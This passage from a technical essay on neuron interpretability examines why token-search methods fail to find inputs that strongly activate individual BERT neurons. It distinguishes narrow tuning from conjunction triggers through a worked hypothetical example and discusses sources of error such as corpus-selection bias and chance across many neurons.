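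match_i = exp(−|e_i − c_i|² / 2s²)

z = match_1 + … + match_m − m + ½, then a = max(0, z)

If every required token is present, z is ½. If one is missing and the token in its place is far from it, z is about −½. A smaller width s makes the tuning narrower, a larger m makes the trigger longer, and the search can maximise either z or a. The neuron should also respond weakly to something irrelevant, because without a competing signal, even a tiny slope can rank tokens usefully.

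If narrow tuning causes gradient-based search to fail, success on z should fall as s shrinks, even when m is 1. If conjunctions are the main problem, success on a should fall as m grows, even when s is large. These neurons would bypass all of BERT's layers, so testing the effect of depth would require training a neuron in a middle layer to produce the same responses.

### One neuron through all the tests

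A hypothetical neuron in layer 6 of BERT-base has an activation of 8 at "school" in "The primary school closed early." A token-swapping search that can change both "primary" and "school" ends with an activation below 2 in 19 of 20 runs. The sentence shows that an activating input exists, so those 19 runs missed it.

The researcher first keeps "school" fixed and tries every token in the position before it. "Primary" gives an activation of 8, "elementary" gives 3, and every other token gives less than 1. The neuron is therefore extremely selective in this sentence, as it must be for Bäuerle and Wexler's explanation to hold.

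Next, the researcher computes the gradient of the pre-activation from 200 random tokens in that position. If "primary" has a median rank of 60, the gradient works well and narrow tuning is not the obstacle. If its median rank is about 15,000, the gradient is useless, and the researcher can find out why by moving the embedding gradually from a random token towards "primary". A response that stays flat until the last tenth of the way would be strong evidence for narrow tuning. A steady rise, with other tokens still ranked higher, would favour misranking.

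Suppose the median rank is 60, and searches succeed in 18 of 20 runs from "The red school closed early." but in only one of 20 from "The red table closed early." This would favour a conjunction trigger. Testing all 61,042 single swaps from the second sentence should confirm that none of them raises the activation noticeably. If one did, the search would have missed it because of its shortlist or its random sampling.

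Switching to the pre-activation shows where the conjunction comes from. If success from "The red table" rises to 16 of 20, the neuron adds up evidence for each word, and the search failed because the activation didn't reflect partial progress. If success stays at one in 20, an earlier layer probably detects the pair and passes on nothing until both words are present.

The researcher also runs a softened search with "school" fixed. If it ends on "private" with an activation of 0.5, annealing has lost a token that token-swapping finds easily, which would be a second fault on the same neuron. Finally, tests on artificial neurons with one or two required tokens and responses of several widths can show whether the number of tokens alone can produce this pattern or whether the narrow response to "primary" also contributes.

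### Sources of error

Choosing neurons by corpus search is convenient, but it favours neurons whose triggers people often write. It would exclude neurons that look dead in the corpus, although some of them may be the most selective of all. Sampling at random from each layer avoids this, but the sample will include neurons that don't respond strongly to anything in the test sentence. Reaching 95 per cent of a tiny maximum means little for those neurons.

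Bäuerle and Wexler started their search from the corpus sentences that activated the neuron most. The surrounding words in those sentences may already help activate the neuron, which would make it easier to find one missing word than in an ordinary sentence. Success from that starting point is therefore only weak evidence that a search from random text would work.

The best token also depends on the sentence. A neuron that responds only to "primary" before "school" might respond to dozens of words before "election", so a sweep in one sentence could overstate its selectivity. Repeating the sweep in 100 sentences takes about 3 million forward passes, or 25 minutes.

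With 36,864 neurons to choose from, chance alone can produce convincing examples. If every neuron were equally easy to activate and each search run succeeded half the time, all ten runs would still fail for about 36 neurons. Anyone who looked only at those neurons would find some that respond to a single token, and could easily conclude that narrow tuning had caused the failures.
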